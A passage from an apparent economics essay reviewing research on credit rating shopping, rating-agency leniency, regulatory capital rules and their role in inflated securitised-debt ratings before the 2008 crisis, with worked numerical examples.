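| Worse of two | -0.56σ | 3% | 71% |
| Middle of three | 0 | 7% | 93% |
| Second best of five | +0.50σ | 18% | over 99% |
| Best of five | +1.16σ | 58% | over 99% |

Taking the worse of two grades fails nearly all applicants who are one σ below the line, but it also fails 29% of those who are one σ above it. With three grades, the middle one counts, so adding a third helps both groups and can never hurt. If the third grade is lower than the other two, the grade that counted before is now the middle one and still counts. Otherwise, the result stays the same or improves.

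The worse-of-two rule applies only to published grades, so an issuer with one good and one bad preliminary rating does best to publish only the good one. Requiring at least two published grades prevents this, but the issuer can still get more than two and drop the worst. With three honest agencies, the worse of the two published grades is then the middle of the three, which is right on average. With ten agencies, the number recognised in the United States in 2024, an issuer that tried them all could publish the top two, and the lower of these would exceed the truth by 1.00σ on average.

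### Third ratings as tiebreakers

*Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2012) tested explanations for why companies pay for a third rating. Between 2000 and 2008, almost all large US corporate bonds had ratings from both S&P and Moody's, and any third rating usually came from Fitch. Most institutions classified a bond by the lower of two ratings or the middle of three. If S&P and Moody's were on opposite sides of the investment-grade line, the bond counted as speculative unless Fitch rated it investment grade. The classification mattered to life insurers, which needed more than three times as much capital for a BB bond as for a BBB one.

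Bongaerts and colleagues found that about a quarter of the added Fitch ratings improved the bond's regulatory grade. Issuers were more likely to have or obtain a Fitch rating when it could break a tie at the investment-grade line. The yield on such a bond fell if Fitch rated it investment grade and did not change if Fitch rated it speculative. The difference was about 0.4 percentage points, or $2 million a year on a $500 million bond.

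Away from that line, adding a Fitch rating had no clear effect on yields. Fitch's ratings also did not significantly improve default forecasts based on Moody's and S&P. Bongaerts and colleagues conclude that companies bought the third rating mainly for its regulatory effect. They distinguish this from rating shopping, by which they mean seeking a better average grade to impress investors. But paying for a grade that can move a bond up across the line but not down is also a way of shopping. Fitch was especially generous to bonds that were just below the line or that Moody's and S&P had rated on opposite sides of it. Because issuers decided when to approach Fitch, the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the rating from whatever led them to ask for it.

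### How much a bank can save by choosing its agencies

Investors can shop too. Basel II let each bank choose which approved agencies to use, as long as it used them consistently. Van Roy simulated the consequences for a medium-sized bank with €10 billion of assets in each of seven euro-area countries. He drew 10,000 random portfolios of loans to companies, banks and governments, using ratings from June 2002, and calculated the required capital under every combination of Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

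The savings were small. On average, a bank needed capital equal to 1.33% of its assets against these loans if it used Moody's alone, and 1.25% if it used all three agencies. That saved €8 million, or about 6% of the requirement. In a more extreme version where every borrower had a rating, the saving was still no more than 10% on average, although it reached €20 million for the Spanish bank.

Adding a second agency usually reduced a bank's capital requirement, even though the bank then had to use the worse of two ratings. This was because the second agency had rated some borrowers that the first had not, and most of those ratings carried a lower risk weight than no rating would have. Van Roy also considered banks that lent only to borrowers that S&P treated at least as favourably as its competitors did, and the requirement still did not fall below its Basel I level.

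These results suggest that a bank gains little by choosing among rating agencies for ordinary loans. They do not cover securitised debt, where a one-notch difference in rating could more than triple the capital requirement and the arranger could redesign the product to suit an agency's model.

### Did shopping inflate the ratings of securitised debt?

If issuers shop for ratings, a security with only one rating should be worse than it looks, because other agencies may have refused to give it the same grade. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, tested this on 30,499 tranches of securitised debt held by 534 CDOs, comparing each tranche's rating at issue with its rating in January 2008. Among tranches of the same type and period, those with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded. For tranches initially rated AAA, the gap between those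 with one rating and those with two was 13.8 points.

In the raw figures, by contrast, tranches with more ratings were downgraded more often. The share downgraded was 13% for tranches with one rating, 16% for those with two and 22% for those with three. One reason to trust the adjusted figures is that single ratings were more common in 2004 than in 2006, and mortgage debt from 2006 did especially badly. But even after adjustment, tranches with three ratings did worse than those with two, which simple shopping does not explain.

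S&P had supplied 70% of the single ratings, and the tranches it rated alone were the most likely to be downgraded. Its model for CDOs of company debt had assumed that defaults in different industries were unrelated, which made a pool look safer. When S&P revised its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals on watch for a possible downgrade, and only S&P had rated 14 of those deals. Mark Adelson, an analyst at Nomura, thought this probably reflected shopping. But only about 6% of the tranches in the sample had a single rating, so Benmelech and Dlugosz doubted that shopping of this kind could explain most of the collapse.

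Griffin and colleagues reached a different conclusion after examining 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, with $1.8 trillion of AAA debt, and following their ratings until June 2010. Moody's and S&P had both rated 85% of the AAA debt, so little of it could have carried only the better of the two ratings. Deals with both ratings also did worse than deals with one. After adjustment for type, year and initial yield, the odds of an "event of default" (a breach of conditions set out in the CDO's prospectus) were 0.37 times as high for deals with one of the two ratings as for deals with both.

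The two studies cover different securities and end at different dates. When Griffin and colleagues looked only at CDOs backed by securitised debt, the type Benmelech and Dlugosz had used, they found the same pattern as in their full sample. But only 11% of their deals had a rating from just one of the two agencies, and those deals may have been unusual in ways the data do not show.

One explanation is that the agencies adjusted to each other. Moody's and S&P often started from very different assumptions about a CDO and still gave AAA ratings to the same share of it, because each could depart from its own model. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P tended to go about 7% above its own model's result. Moody's also moved towards S&P, by about half as much. The deals with the largest adjustments later suffered larger downgrades than the others, which suggests that the adjustments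 did not reflect useful information missing from the models. S&P also later cut its ratings more than Moody's did on the deals whose loans S&P had originally considered riskier.

In the calculation for honest graders, issuers have little to gain from shopping when grades are highly correlated. But grades can also agree because the stricter agency has raised its grades to match the more lenient one, for fear of losing business. An issuer then has no low grade to hide, so forcing it to disclose every rating would reveal nothing, and using the worse of two ratings would not help either.

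## Why graders become lenient

An agency that grades a client too generously earns a fee now but risks later fees, because investors may stop trusting its ratings. The agencies have long said this risk keeps them honest. But once a rating has legal force, some customers will keep paying for it even if they no longer believe it.

### The regulatory licence

In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, Partnoy (1999) tried to explain why rating agencies were prospering even though he thought their ratings had been getting less informative since the mid-1970s. The agencies had failed to foresee a series of defaults, and most ratings did not change when the credit quality of most bonds fell sharply in October 1998.

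Partnoy's explanation was the regulatory licence, an agency's power to decide how the law applies to a bond, which he treated as property that the agency can sell. A company that wants insurers to buy its bonds needs an investment-grade rating, whatever anyone thinks of the analysis behind it. The SEC recognised only a few agencies, which gave them market power. Partnoy argued that they had shifted from selling information to selling licences, which was far more lucrative and depended less on accuracy. Thomas McGuire, an executive vice president at Moody's, told an SEC gathering in 1995 that regulators' use of ratings was a "chronic sickness" in his business.

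Partnoy's evidence was circumstantial. The agencies' high profits could also have come from reputations built over decades, and ratings did correlate with defaults. Between 1900 and 1943, about 10% of the debt that Moody's rated Aaa defaulted, against more than 40% of the debt it rated Ba. Partnoy replied that this correlation overstates how informative ratings are, because an agency can downgrade a borrower after the bad news is public, and the downgrade itself makes borrowing more expensive. When S&P and Moody's downgraded $1.1 billion of Chrysler's debt in 1991, the company's interest costs rose by $38 million a year. To separate the value of the licence from the value of the information, researchers needed ratings that gained legal force while their content stayed the same.

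### What official status was worth

In February 2003, the SEC recognised a fourth rating agency, the Canadian firm Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS). Investors could already read DBRS's ratings of American companies, so recognition changed only what regulators let them do based on those ratings. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found that bond yields then moved in the direction implied by the DBRS rating. If DBRS rated a company one notch higher than the other agencies did, the company's cost of debt fell by 0.39 percentage points, which is $1.95 million a year on a $500 million bond.

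The effect on yields came from companies that DBRS rated more favourably than its competitors did, and it was larger near the investment-grade cutoff. This fits the licence explanation because, as with the third ratings that companies bought from Fitch, one more recognised rating could often improve a bond's regulatory classification and would seldom worsen it. It fits less well with the idea that investors took the SEC's approval as a sign that DBRS was good at its job, since low DBRS ratings should then have raised yields about as much as high ones lowered them.

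Kisgen and Strahan measured what a favourable rating was worth to borrowers. Whether that value also makes an agency lenient depends on what the agency would lose by being lenient.

### When checking stops paying

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models an agency that chooses how much information to gather about issuers and what fee to charge them. The paper's main result also appears in a simpler version with made-up numbers.

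Suppose 100 issuers each want to sell $100 million of bonds, and each needs a top grade to do so. Sixty have good projects, each worth $5 million more than it costs. The other forty have bad projects, each of which loses $4 million. The rating agency can find out whether a project is good for $500,000 per issuer. Investors know whether the agency checks, and they price the bonds accordingly. The agency can set its fees high enough to capture all the gains.

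The agency checks every issuer because it earns more that way. It passes the 60 good issuers and earns $250 million, which is 60 × $5 million minus $50 million for the checks. If it passed everyone unchecked, investors would pay what the average bond is worth, and the agency would earn $140 million, which is $300 million minus $160 million.

Now a regulator lowers the capital requirement for top-graded bonds, which makes each issue worth more to the banks that buy it. They pay more for the bonds, and the agency raises its fee. A strict agency collects this benefit on 60 issues and a lenient one on 100:

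| Regulatory benefit per issue | Profit from checking | Profit from passing everyone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $250m | $140m | Check |
| $1m | $310m | $240m | Check |
| $2m | $370m | $340m | Check |
| $2.75m | $415m | $415m | Either |
| $3m | $430m | $440m | Pass everyone |
| $4m | $490m | $540m | Pass everyone |

Passing a bad issuer costs the agency $4 million in lower bond prices. Giving up the checks saves $50 million, or $1.25 million for each of the 40 bad issuers. The agency therefore stops checking at $4 million minus $1.25 million, or $2.75 million. Beyond that point, everyone knows the top grade contains no information, but banks still want it.

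A benefit of this size is realistic. Under the Basel II weights, a bank that holds $100 million of AAA debt instead of BBB debt needs $6.4 million less capital. If capital costs the bank a net 10% a year, the lower requirement saves it $640,000 a year, or $3.2 million over five years.

The agency stops checking at a lower benefit when products are harder to analyse. If a check costs $1 million instead of $500,000, it stops at a benefit of $1.5 million. Cheaper information raises this threshold but doesn't prevent leniency, because at any benefit above $4 million the agency gains by passing issuers it knows to be bad. *Bank ratings* (Hau, Langfield and Marques-Ibanez, 2013) cites a model by Matthias Efing in which an agency with free and complete information still inflates its ratings, because it can share with issuers the extra revenue from selling overrated debt to banks that want to hold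 less capital.

A smaller regulatory benefit can make ratings either more or less accurate. Suppose 60 of the 100 issuers are good and the agency's checks err equally often in both directions. Cutting the error rate by one percentage point then lets through 0.6 more good issuers and 0.4 fewer bad ones on average, a net gain of 0.2 passes. The regulatory benefit makes each extra pass more valuable, so it gives the agency a reason to be more careful. If 60 of the issuers were bad, greater accuracy would reduce the number of passes, and the benefit would discourage accuracy. Opp and colleagues conclude that favouring top-rated debt always increases the amount of it. They also conclude that a small advantage may improve or worsen accuracy, and that a large enough one makes the agency stop gathering information.

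### When reputation restrains a grader

Nobody is deceived in that model, so the agency has no reputation to lose. *Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) instead studies an agency whose honesty investors cannot observe and must judge by how its past ratings turned out. The agency can build trust by being strict and later exploit it by being lenient.

Suppose an agency could earn $100 million a year by giving top grades to every complex product that arrangers bring to it, but only half of the products deserve them. Leniency then brings in an extra $50 million a year. But each year there is a 5% chance that the agency will be exposed and lose all its future business, which it values at ten times its annual income from honest grading.

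| Situation | Extra income from leniency | Expected loss from exposure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other business | $50m | 5% × 10 × $50m = $25m | Lenient |
| $100m a year from other ratings | $50m | 5% × 10 × $150m = $75m | Strict |
| The same, but complex products triple | $150m | 5% × 10 × $250m = $125m | Lenient |
| $100m from other ratings, but a 3% chance of exposure | $50m | 3% × 10 × $150m = $45m | Lenient |
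| $100m from other ratings, but half of all business survives exposure | $50m | 5% × 10 × $75m = $37.5m | Lenient |

The first three rows illustrate the main conclusion of Mathis and colleagues, that reputation alone keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than complex products. An agency that was honest for decades while rating mostly company bonds can therefore become lenient when securitisation takes off, even if its managers and how it charges stay the same. In their model, this happens once its reputation is good enough to be worth exploiting.

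In the fourth row, exposure is less likely because few borrowers default in a boom. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, reached a similar result with a model in which agencies compete, issuers can choose which ratings to buy, and some investors take ratings at face value. Agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when there are more of these investors and when failures are rare. Adding a competitor can make matters worse because it lets issuers shop for ratings.

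Charles Calomiris, whose argument Hau and colleagues summarise, thinks that many of the banks and funds that bought securitised debt knew its ratings were inflated. Inflated ratings let them borrow more and report higher short-term profits, and any later losses fell largely on the people whose money they managed. An agency therefore gains as much from inflating a rating when buyers don't care about its accuracy as when they are fooled by it.

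The last row adds Partnoy's licence to the calculation. If the law still requires a rating from one of a few recognised agencies, a discredited agency keeps some of its business, so the threat of exposure is a weaker deterrent.

### Fitch's growth and the older agencies

In the late 1990s and early 2000s Fitch grew, partly by buying smaller agencies, from a minor participant into a serious competitor of S&P and Moody's. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used differences in Fitch's growth across industries. Where Fitch had a larger share of the ratings, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings. Their ratings also matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well. Issuers choosing the best of several honest grades cannot easily explain the change, because it appeared in the older agencies' own ratings.

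However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose companies deserved higher ratings. When Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The evidence that competition inflated company ratings is therefore mixed.

### Adjustments that enlarged AAA tranches

The evidence of leniency is stronger for CDOs, because researchers can compare the ratings with the output of the agency's own model. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) made this comparison for 916 deals. The agency they studied often departed from its model in ways that made the AAA tranche larger, and these adjustments grew over time.

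Griffin and Tang found that the adjustments had little to do with information the model left out, such as the skill of a deal's manager, which could have justified them. The adjustments were largest where the model allowed the least AAA debt, as one would expect if analysts were trying to raise the AAA portion of every deal to the size arrangers wanted. Larger adjustments were again followed by worse downgrades.

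The agency had also loosened its default-rate standard. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the standard it had set for AA. Taking both departures into account, Griffin and Tang calculated that the average AAA tranche had only as much protection against losses as the agency's model required for BBB.

Pressure from clients is one explanation for lenient grades. Griffin and Tang, cited by Hau and colleagues, found that teams that worked closely with clients produced more favourable ratings than teams at the same agency that monitored deals afterwards. Because the teams shared an agency, a difference in general ability or methods is a less likely cause.

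### Better ratings for bigger customers

A bank that issues securitised debt also has a credit rating of its own. Hau and colleagues tested whether agencies gave more lenient ratings to banks that brought them more securitisation business.

The researchers collected quarterly ratings of 369 American and European banks from 1990 to 2011. They ranked the banks from safest to riskiest, first by rating and then by expected default frequency two years later. Expected default frequency is an estimate of default risk that a division of Moody's calculates mainly from share prices and debts. A bank that ranked 20th out of 100 by rating but 50th by later risk had been overrated by 30 places. Because the method compares banks with each other, it cannot detect inflation that raised all their ratings equally.

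Rating agencies gave better ratings to banks that gave them more securitised debt to rate. An increase of two standard deviations in this business was associated with a bank being placed 10 positions too high in a ranking of 100 banks. A similar increase in a bank's size was associated with 15 positions, roughly the difference between A- and A. That difference cut a bank's borrowing costs by about 0.4 percentage points.

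Large banks may get better ratings partly because governments are more likely to rescue them, which makes lending to them safer. But a considerable bias remained when the researchers used separate ratings that ignore government support. The agencies may also have honestly underestimated dangers at large banks that only the crisis revealed. The size effect was about half as large when the researchers compared ratings with risk at the same date, so hindsight could account for up to half of it.

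The link with securitisation is better evidence of a conflict of interest, because the same bank could be an important customer of one agency and a minor customer of another. The link did not depend on banks guaranteeing the securities they issued, which would have tied the two kinds of rating together. But the researchers totalled each bank's securitisation business over the whole period, so they could not show that the business came before the favourable rating. A bank might have taken its business to an agency that already thought well of it.

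The same data only partly support the reputation models. Ratings ranked banks better two years before a crisis than in normal times, with a correlation between the two rankings of about 0.32, compared with 0.18. But errors were also smaller after three years of rapid credit growth, while the models suggest they should be larger in a boom.

### The first ratings, before regulators used them

If legal force and payment by issuers spoil ratings, then ratings without either should be useful. John Moody's 1909 ratings of nearly 1,300 railway bonds offer a test, because investors paid for them, the book containing them carried no advertisements, and no regulation referred to them.

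In *The Value of Ratings*, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2026) compared bonds that Moody had given the same grade. The yields on some of these bonds had suggested that investors thought them safer than the grade implied. Over about a year, their yields rose by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points relative to the others. They did not fall back within that time, as they might have if investors had discovered that Moody was wrong.

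Moody graded railways using only public information. Figures such as how far a railway's earnings exceeded its interest payments explain more than 80% of the variation in his grades. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a simple letter grade helped investors who could not easily analyse railway accounts. The effect was about 0.3 percentage points for railways with no directors from the leading bond-underwriting firms and close to zero for those with at least three, so investors apparently relied on the grade where they had no other assurance.

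The ratings also made bonds easier to trade. Dealers sell bonds for slightly more than they pay, and this gap (the bid-ask spread) tends to widen when they fear that customers know more about a bond than they do. In a simple comparison, the spread on rated bonds fell by 0.54% of the price relative to unrated ones. But Moody had chosen well-known railways, whose bonds might have become easier to trade anyway. Bernstein and colleagues therefore used the fact that he rated every bond of any railway he covered, including obscure bonds he would otherwise have ignored. For these, the estimated fall was about 3% of the price. This larger figure applies only to bonds that seldom traded, and only about 7% of the bonds in the comparison had no rating.

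Investment bankers were openly hostile to the new ratings, as one would expect if the ratings reduced the bankers' advantage over ordinary investors. The 1909 ratings differed from modern ones in who paid for them and in having no legal force, so the study cannot show which difference mattered more.

### Why company ratings held up better

Company ratings kept much of their value in predicting default even after issuers began to pay for them and regulators came to rely on them. Lower-rated companies still defaulted more often than higher-rated ones in the S&P figures for 1981 to 2009. Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo (2014), in *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?*, found that the agencies had become stricter. A company with the same financial characteristics received a rating about three notches lower in 2009 than in 1985, although defaults had declined.

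The same agencies, paid in the same way and with the same official status, thus became stricter with companies while being generous to CDOs. Kisgen and Strahan found that the regulatory licence was valuable for company bonds too. Neither the licence nor payment by issuers can therefore cause rating inflation without some further condition.

One such condition is that outsiders cannot easily check the grade. A large company publishes accounts, usually has traded shares, and belongs to an industry whose defaults have long been recorded, so other analysts will probably notice if an agency grades it three notches too high. But few investors could analyse the thousands of loans behind a CDO, and those loans had too short a record to check the ratings against.

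The arranger of a CDO can also redesign it. A company would have to change fundamentally to get a AAA rating, but an arranger can resize a tranche or swap some of the loans until the deal just passes. This lets arrangers use any weakness in the agency's model to issue more AAA debt.

The customers differed too. Hau and colleagues found 1,189 securitisation issuers between 1990 and 2012, but the largest 200 accounted for 90% of the market. An agency that lost one of these large issuers could lose a long series of deals, while a typical company that left over a downgrade took much less business with it.

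The regulatory benefit was also larger for some securitised debt, because Basel II treated poorly rated tranches much more harshly than company bonds. But those rules took effect too late to explain the generous CDO ratings of 2004 to 2006.

Bank ratings fall somewhere in between. Outside crises, Hau and colleagues found no useful relation between rating and later risk among the best-rated three-quarters of banks, so an A- bank was about as safe as a AAA one. Banks are harder to analyse than most companies, and the agencies made smaller errors with banks whose assets were mainly ordinary loans.

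## What the rules contributed to the 2008 crisis

Basel II took effect too late to have led banks into AAA mortgage debt before the 2008 crisis, though a popular account blames it for doing so. Efing (2016) notes in *Arbitraging the Basel securitization framework* that Germany put the rules into force in January 2007 and that European banks could keep to the older ones for another year. By then arrangers had sold most of the mortgage securities that later failed. American banks were never subject to all of Basel II, but a 2001 US rule had given them nearly the same risk weights for securitised debt.

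### Which rules applied where

| In force | Institutions | Treatment of private mortgage securities |
|---|---|---|
| Basel I, agreed in 1988 | Banks in most rich countries | Weight of at least 50%, whatever the rating |
| 1997 or earlier | US life insurers | Capital of 0.3% for AAA to A, 1% for BBB, 4% for BB |
| January 2002 | US banks | Weight of 20% for AAA and AA, 50% for A, 100% for BBB, 200% for BB |
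| 2004 | Five large US investment banks | Mostly the firms' own models |
| January 2007 to January 2008 | EU banks | Basel II weights |

The table leaves out European insurers because, according to the Joint Forum, the EU's solvency rules had no separate charge for credit risk, although some national rules referred to ratings.

Before the American rule of 2001, usually called the Recourse Rule, a US bank needed at least $4 million of capital against $100 million of private mortgage securities, according to Miller's *The Recourse Rule, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Financial Crisis* (2017). The new rule reduced that to $1.6 million for securities rated AAA or AA, the same as for securities from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that Congress had created. It required $16 million for BB securities. The FDIC's *Final Rule to Amend the Regulatory Capital Treatment of Recourse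 Arrangements* (2001) let banks apply the reductions early and put off the increases until the end of 2002.

Some commenters on the draft raised the main objections with the regulators, namely that ratings were never meant for setting bank capital and that an agency could hardly be objective about a securitisation when the bank behind it was paying the fee. The Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001) replied that investors' reliance on ratings exerted market discipline on the agencies. But the rule itself weakened that discipline by making the regulatory licence more valuable.

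The regulators acted on a complaint about rating shopping. The draft had let a bank use the highest rating of a traded security, and the final rule required the lowest. But a security still needed only one rating, so issuers could keep hiding any others. The regulators also kept the power to override a rating they thought inappropriate.

The SEC's 2004 regime for investment banks relied less on the agencies. It let Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley replace the fixed haircuts of the 1975 rule with estimates from their own models if they accepted SEC supervision of their entire corporate groups. To judge whether trading partners would pay, the firms could use agency ratings or, with the SEC's approval, their own grades. The parent companies calculated their capital using methods similar to those in Basel II. Miller mentions a study of this regime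 by Taylor Nadauld and Shane Sherlund, but the study has no data on which securities the investment banks held.

### One pool of mortgages, packaged twice

Suppose an American bank in 2005 owns $1 billion of home loans that qualify for the 50% risk weight. It needs $40 million of capital. It then turns the loans into tranches, with made-up but plausible sizes:

| Tranche | Size | Capital rate | Capital if a bank holds it |
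|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | $800m | 1.6% | $12.8m |
| AA | $80m | 1.6% | $1.3m |
| A | $50m | 4% | $2.0m |
| BBB | $40m | 8% | $3.2m |
| BB | $10m | 16% | $1.6m |
| First loss, unrated | $20m | 100% | $20.0m |
| Total | $1,000m | | $40.9m |

If banks keep every tranche, they need about as much capital as before. They reduce the requirement by selling the riskiest tranches to someone not subject to the bank rules, such as a hedge fund. After selling the BB and first-loss tranches, banks still hold 97% of the original debt but need only $19.3 million of capital, less than half the earlier requirement.

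The BBB tranches are harder to sell because banks need five times as much capital to hold them as to hold AAA debt. An arranger therefore buys the BBB tranches of 25 similar pools, $1 billion in all, and repackages them as a CDO. It obtains AAA ratings on $750 million, AA on $100 million, A on $60 million and BBB on $50 million, and a hedge fund takes the $40 million first-loss piece. Banks would have needed $80 million of capital to hold the original BBB tranches, but they need $20 million to hold the rated tranches of the CDO. Repayment still depends on the same mortgages, although three-quarters of the debt backed by the BBB tranches is now rated AAA.

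Suppose every pool loses 5% of its value. The first $30 million of losses in each pool wipes out the first-loss and BB tranches, and the next $20 million destroys half of the BBB tranche. The CDO loses $500 million. Its junior tranches absorb $250 million of that, and its AAA investors lose the other $250 million, a third of their money. If losses reach 7%, the CDO is worthless, while the AAA tranches of the original pools have lost nothing.

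### Downgrades, prices and realised losses

The actual figures show the same split. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating. But by the end of 2009, only about 4% of the AAA subprime tranches issued from 2005 to 2007 had suffered losses or were about to. The share was about 10% for securities backed by "Alt-A" loans, which rank between prime and subprime, and 71% for AAA tranches of CDOs. Miller cites a finding by Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams that write-downs on CDO tranches averaged 65%.

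The market prices of ordinary AAA mortgage securities fell much further than the payments on them. An index of these prices dropped about 70% between January 2007 and December 2008, according to figures cited in *Bank Capital Regulation with an Opportunistic Rating Agency* (Efing, 2013). Some of this was panic or a shortage of buyers. Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace calculated that prices in the market for insurance on subprime securities at times implied default rates above 100%, which is impossible.

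An investor that could wait might therefore get back nearly all its money on a mortgage tranche downgraded from AAA to junk, but many could not wait. Under the 2001 rule, a bank had to use the new rating as soon as a rating changed, so a downgrade from AAA to BB raised the capital required for a $100 million holding from $1.6 million to $16 million, even if nobody had missed a payment. A bank without $14.4 million of spare capital was under the same pressure to sell as the insurers that Ellul and colleagues studied.

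### AIG's collateral calls

Private contracts at the insurance group AIG contained similar cutoffs. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps on highly rated debt. If the insured debt lost market value, the buyer could demand collateral from AIG. In many contracts, the amount also depended on AIG's own credit rating.

Suppose AIG has insured a $1 billion CDO tranche that is now worth $800 million, so the buyer of the insurance would have a $200 million claim at that price. The contract lets AIG leave $80 million of the claim unsecured while it is rated AA-, but requires it to secure the full amount if its rating falls to A-. AIG must therefore post $120 million in collateral before the downgrade and another $80 million after it, even though nothing about the CDO has changed.

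Goldman Sachs made the first large collateral demand, for $1.8 billion, in July 2007. AIG disputed the amount, because the CDOs hardly traded and nobody could be sure of their price. More demands followed over the next year as CDO prices and ratings fell. On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, S&P, Moody's and Fitch all downgraded AIG, which entitled its trading partners to more than $10 billion of additional collateral. AIG did not have the cash, and it was also losing money fast in a separate business that lent out its securities. The Federal Reserve agreed the next day to lend it up to $85 billion.

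Capital rules helped AIG grow as an insurer of debt. At the end of 2007 it had sold about $527 billion of credit default swaps, and AIG said $379 billion of them were for banks, mainly in Europe, that wanted to reduce their required capital. But those swaps covered company loans and good-quality mortgages, while the collateral calls that ruined AIG came mostly from about $78 billion of swaps on CDOs. AIG is therefore good evidence that a downgrade can turn a slow decline into a sudden shortage of cash, but weaker evidence that regulators' use of ratings caused the shortage.

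### Did capital rules create the demand for AAA debt?

The effect of capital rules is hard to isolate in home loans, because borrowers and lenders also lied and lending standards fell. Stanton and Wallace (2012), in *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage*, therefore studied commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), which are backed by loans on offices, shops, hotels and apartment blocks. The buyers were mostly professionals, and measures of loan quality, such as the size of the loan relative to the property's value, showed no strong trend from 1995 to 2008. The Recourse Rule had cut the capital that banks needed for AAA and AA CMBS by 80%, from $8 million to $1.6 million per $100 million held, but left the requirement for BBB unchanged.

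From 2002 to 2006, yields on AAA and AA CMBS fell relative to yields on company bonds with the same ratings. Yields on BBB CMBS did not. This is what one would expect if buyers were paying for the lower capital requirement on AAA and AA securities. The agencies also required less protection against losses. AAA tranches in the 2005 deals could withstand losses of about 13% of the pool. Stanton and Wallace calculate that with the greater protection of 2000, senior investors in most of these deals would have lost nothing.

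They also simulated defaults over ten years, using the loan prices of the time to estimate risk. Half of the simulated pools lost 7% or more, while BBB tranches issued from 2004 to 2007 could withstand losses of only 4.6% to 5.5%. An et al., in *What is subordination about*, likewise found only a very weak relation between the cushions and credit risk.

The evidence that the cushions were too thin is stronger than the evidence linking this to the capital rule. Cushions had been shrinking since the late 1990s, before the rule took effect. Banks held 8.5% of CMBS in 2007, while half were held by insurers, whose requirements for these securities did not change in 2002. The yield comparison starts in July 2002, six months after the rule took effect, so it cannot show whether the gap was already narrowing before the rule.

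Stanton and Wallace also found that agencies upgraded CMBS to AA or AAA more readily than residential mortgage securities. Stanton and Wallace treat the residential securities as unaffected by the Recourse Rule, but the rule also cut the capital required for AAA ones, from about $4 million to $1.6 million per $100 million held. The comparison is therefore between a large reduction for CMBS and a smaller one for residential securities.

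Efing's study of German banks has better data on which banks bought which securities. He used the central bank's quarterly records of each bank's securitised holdings from 2007 to 2012 and compared securities with the same risk weight. A yield one percentage point higher made a bank 34% more likely to buy a security. For banks close to the 8% minimum capital ratio, the same difference in yield nearly doubled the probability of buying. Banks with ratios above 17% did not favour higher yields.

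Tightly constrained banks chose securities that paid 0.25 percentage points more than those chosen by unconstrained banks but required 4.8 cents less capital per euro. Efing estimates that the promised return on the required capital was about four times as high. These securities were riskier, as more of the underlying loans were behind on their payments nine months later. Constrained banks were also more likely to buy securities whose ratings looked too high for their yields.

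Efing tested whether weak banks like risk whatever the rules by replacing the regulatory capital ratio with equity divided by total assets. If owners of banks with little equity were taking risks with other people's money, this plain ratio should have predicted the pattern at least as well, but it did not. Efing concedes that this does not prove causation. In the published version, *Reaching for Yield in the ABS Market* (2020), he also found no evidence that differences in the banks' sophistication explained their choices. But his data start in 2007, so they show how banks responded to Basel II rather than why they bought mortgage debt during the boom.

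In the early 2000s, low interest rates left some American life insurers with losses they had not yet had to record in their accounts. Merrill, Nadauld and Strahan (2017), in *Final Demand for Structured Finance Securities*, found that these insurers increased their holdings of highly rated securitised debt. This debt paid more than other bonds with the same rating because its losses were likely to come all at once in a bad economy, and the capital rules ignored that difference in risk. An earlier version of the study, which Miller describes, covered 2003 to 2007 and found that insurers closer to their minimum capital held more of this debt.

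The evidence on American banks is mixed. Miller found that after the Recourse Rule, large banks that were active in securitisation increased their holdings of highly rated tranches relative to their assets, while smaller banks showed little change. But Isil Erel, Taylor Nadauld and René Stulz found no direct sign that banks bought these tranches to save capital. They attribute the holdings to banks keeping some of the tranches they created, perhaps to reassure buyers or because they had not yet sold them. The two explanations are compatible, since a low capital requirement makes unsold tranches cheaper to keep.

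### Bad models, fees and careless investors

The most important rival explanation is that the agencies and investors misjudged how mortgages would fail. House prices had not fallen nationwide in the United States since the 1930s, so models fitted to recent decades gave little weight to such a fall, which mattered most for CDOs.

In the example, suppose each of the 25 BBB tranches has a 5% chance of losing everything and otherwise pays in full. The CDO's AAA investors lose money only if at least seven fail. If failures are independent, the chance is about 1 in 6,000. If a national slump would make all 25 fail together, the chance is 1 in 20. An honest analyst who misjudged the correlation could therefore give a AAA rating to a tranche that was far too risky for it.

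Bad information made this worse. Stanton and Wallace recount that Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee investigated the lender Washington Mutual, described a 2005 internal review that found fraud in 58% of one top loan officer's loans and 83% of another's. Even a good model would have produced wrong results for such loans.

Griffin and Tang found that AAA tranches were often larger than the agency's own model allowed, so honest error cannot be the whole explanation. The fees that issuers pay agencies are a likely reason, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the capital rules, because issuers want high ratings partly to reach buyers who need them.

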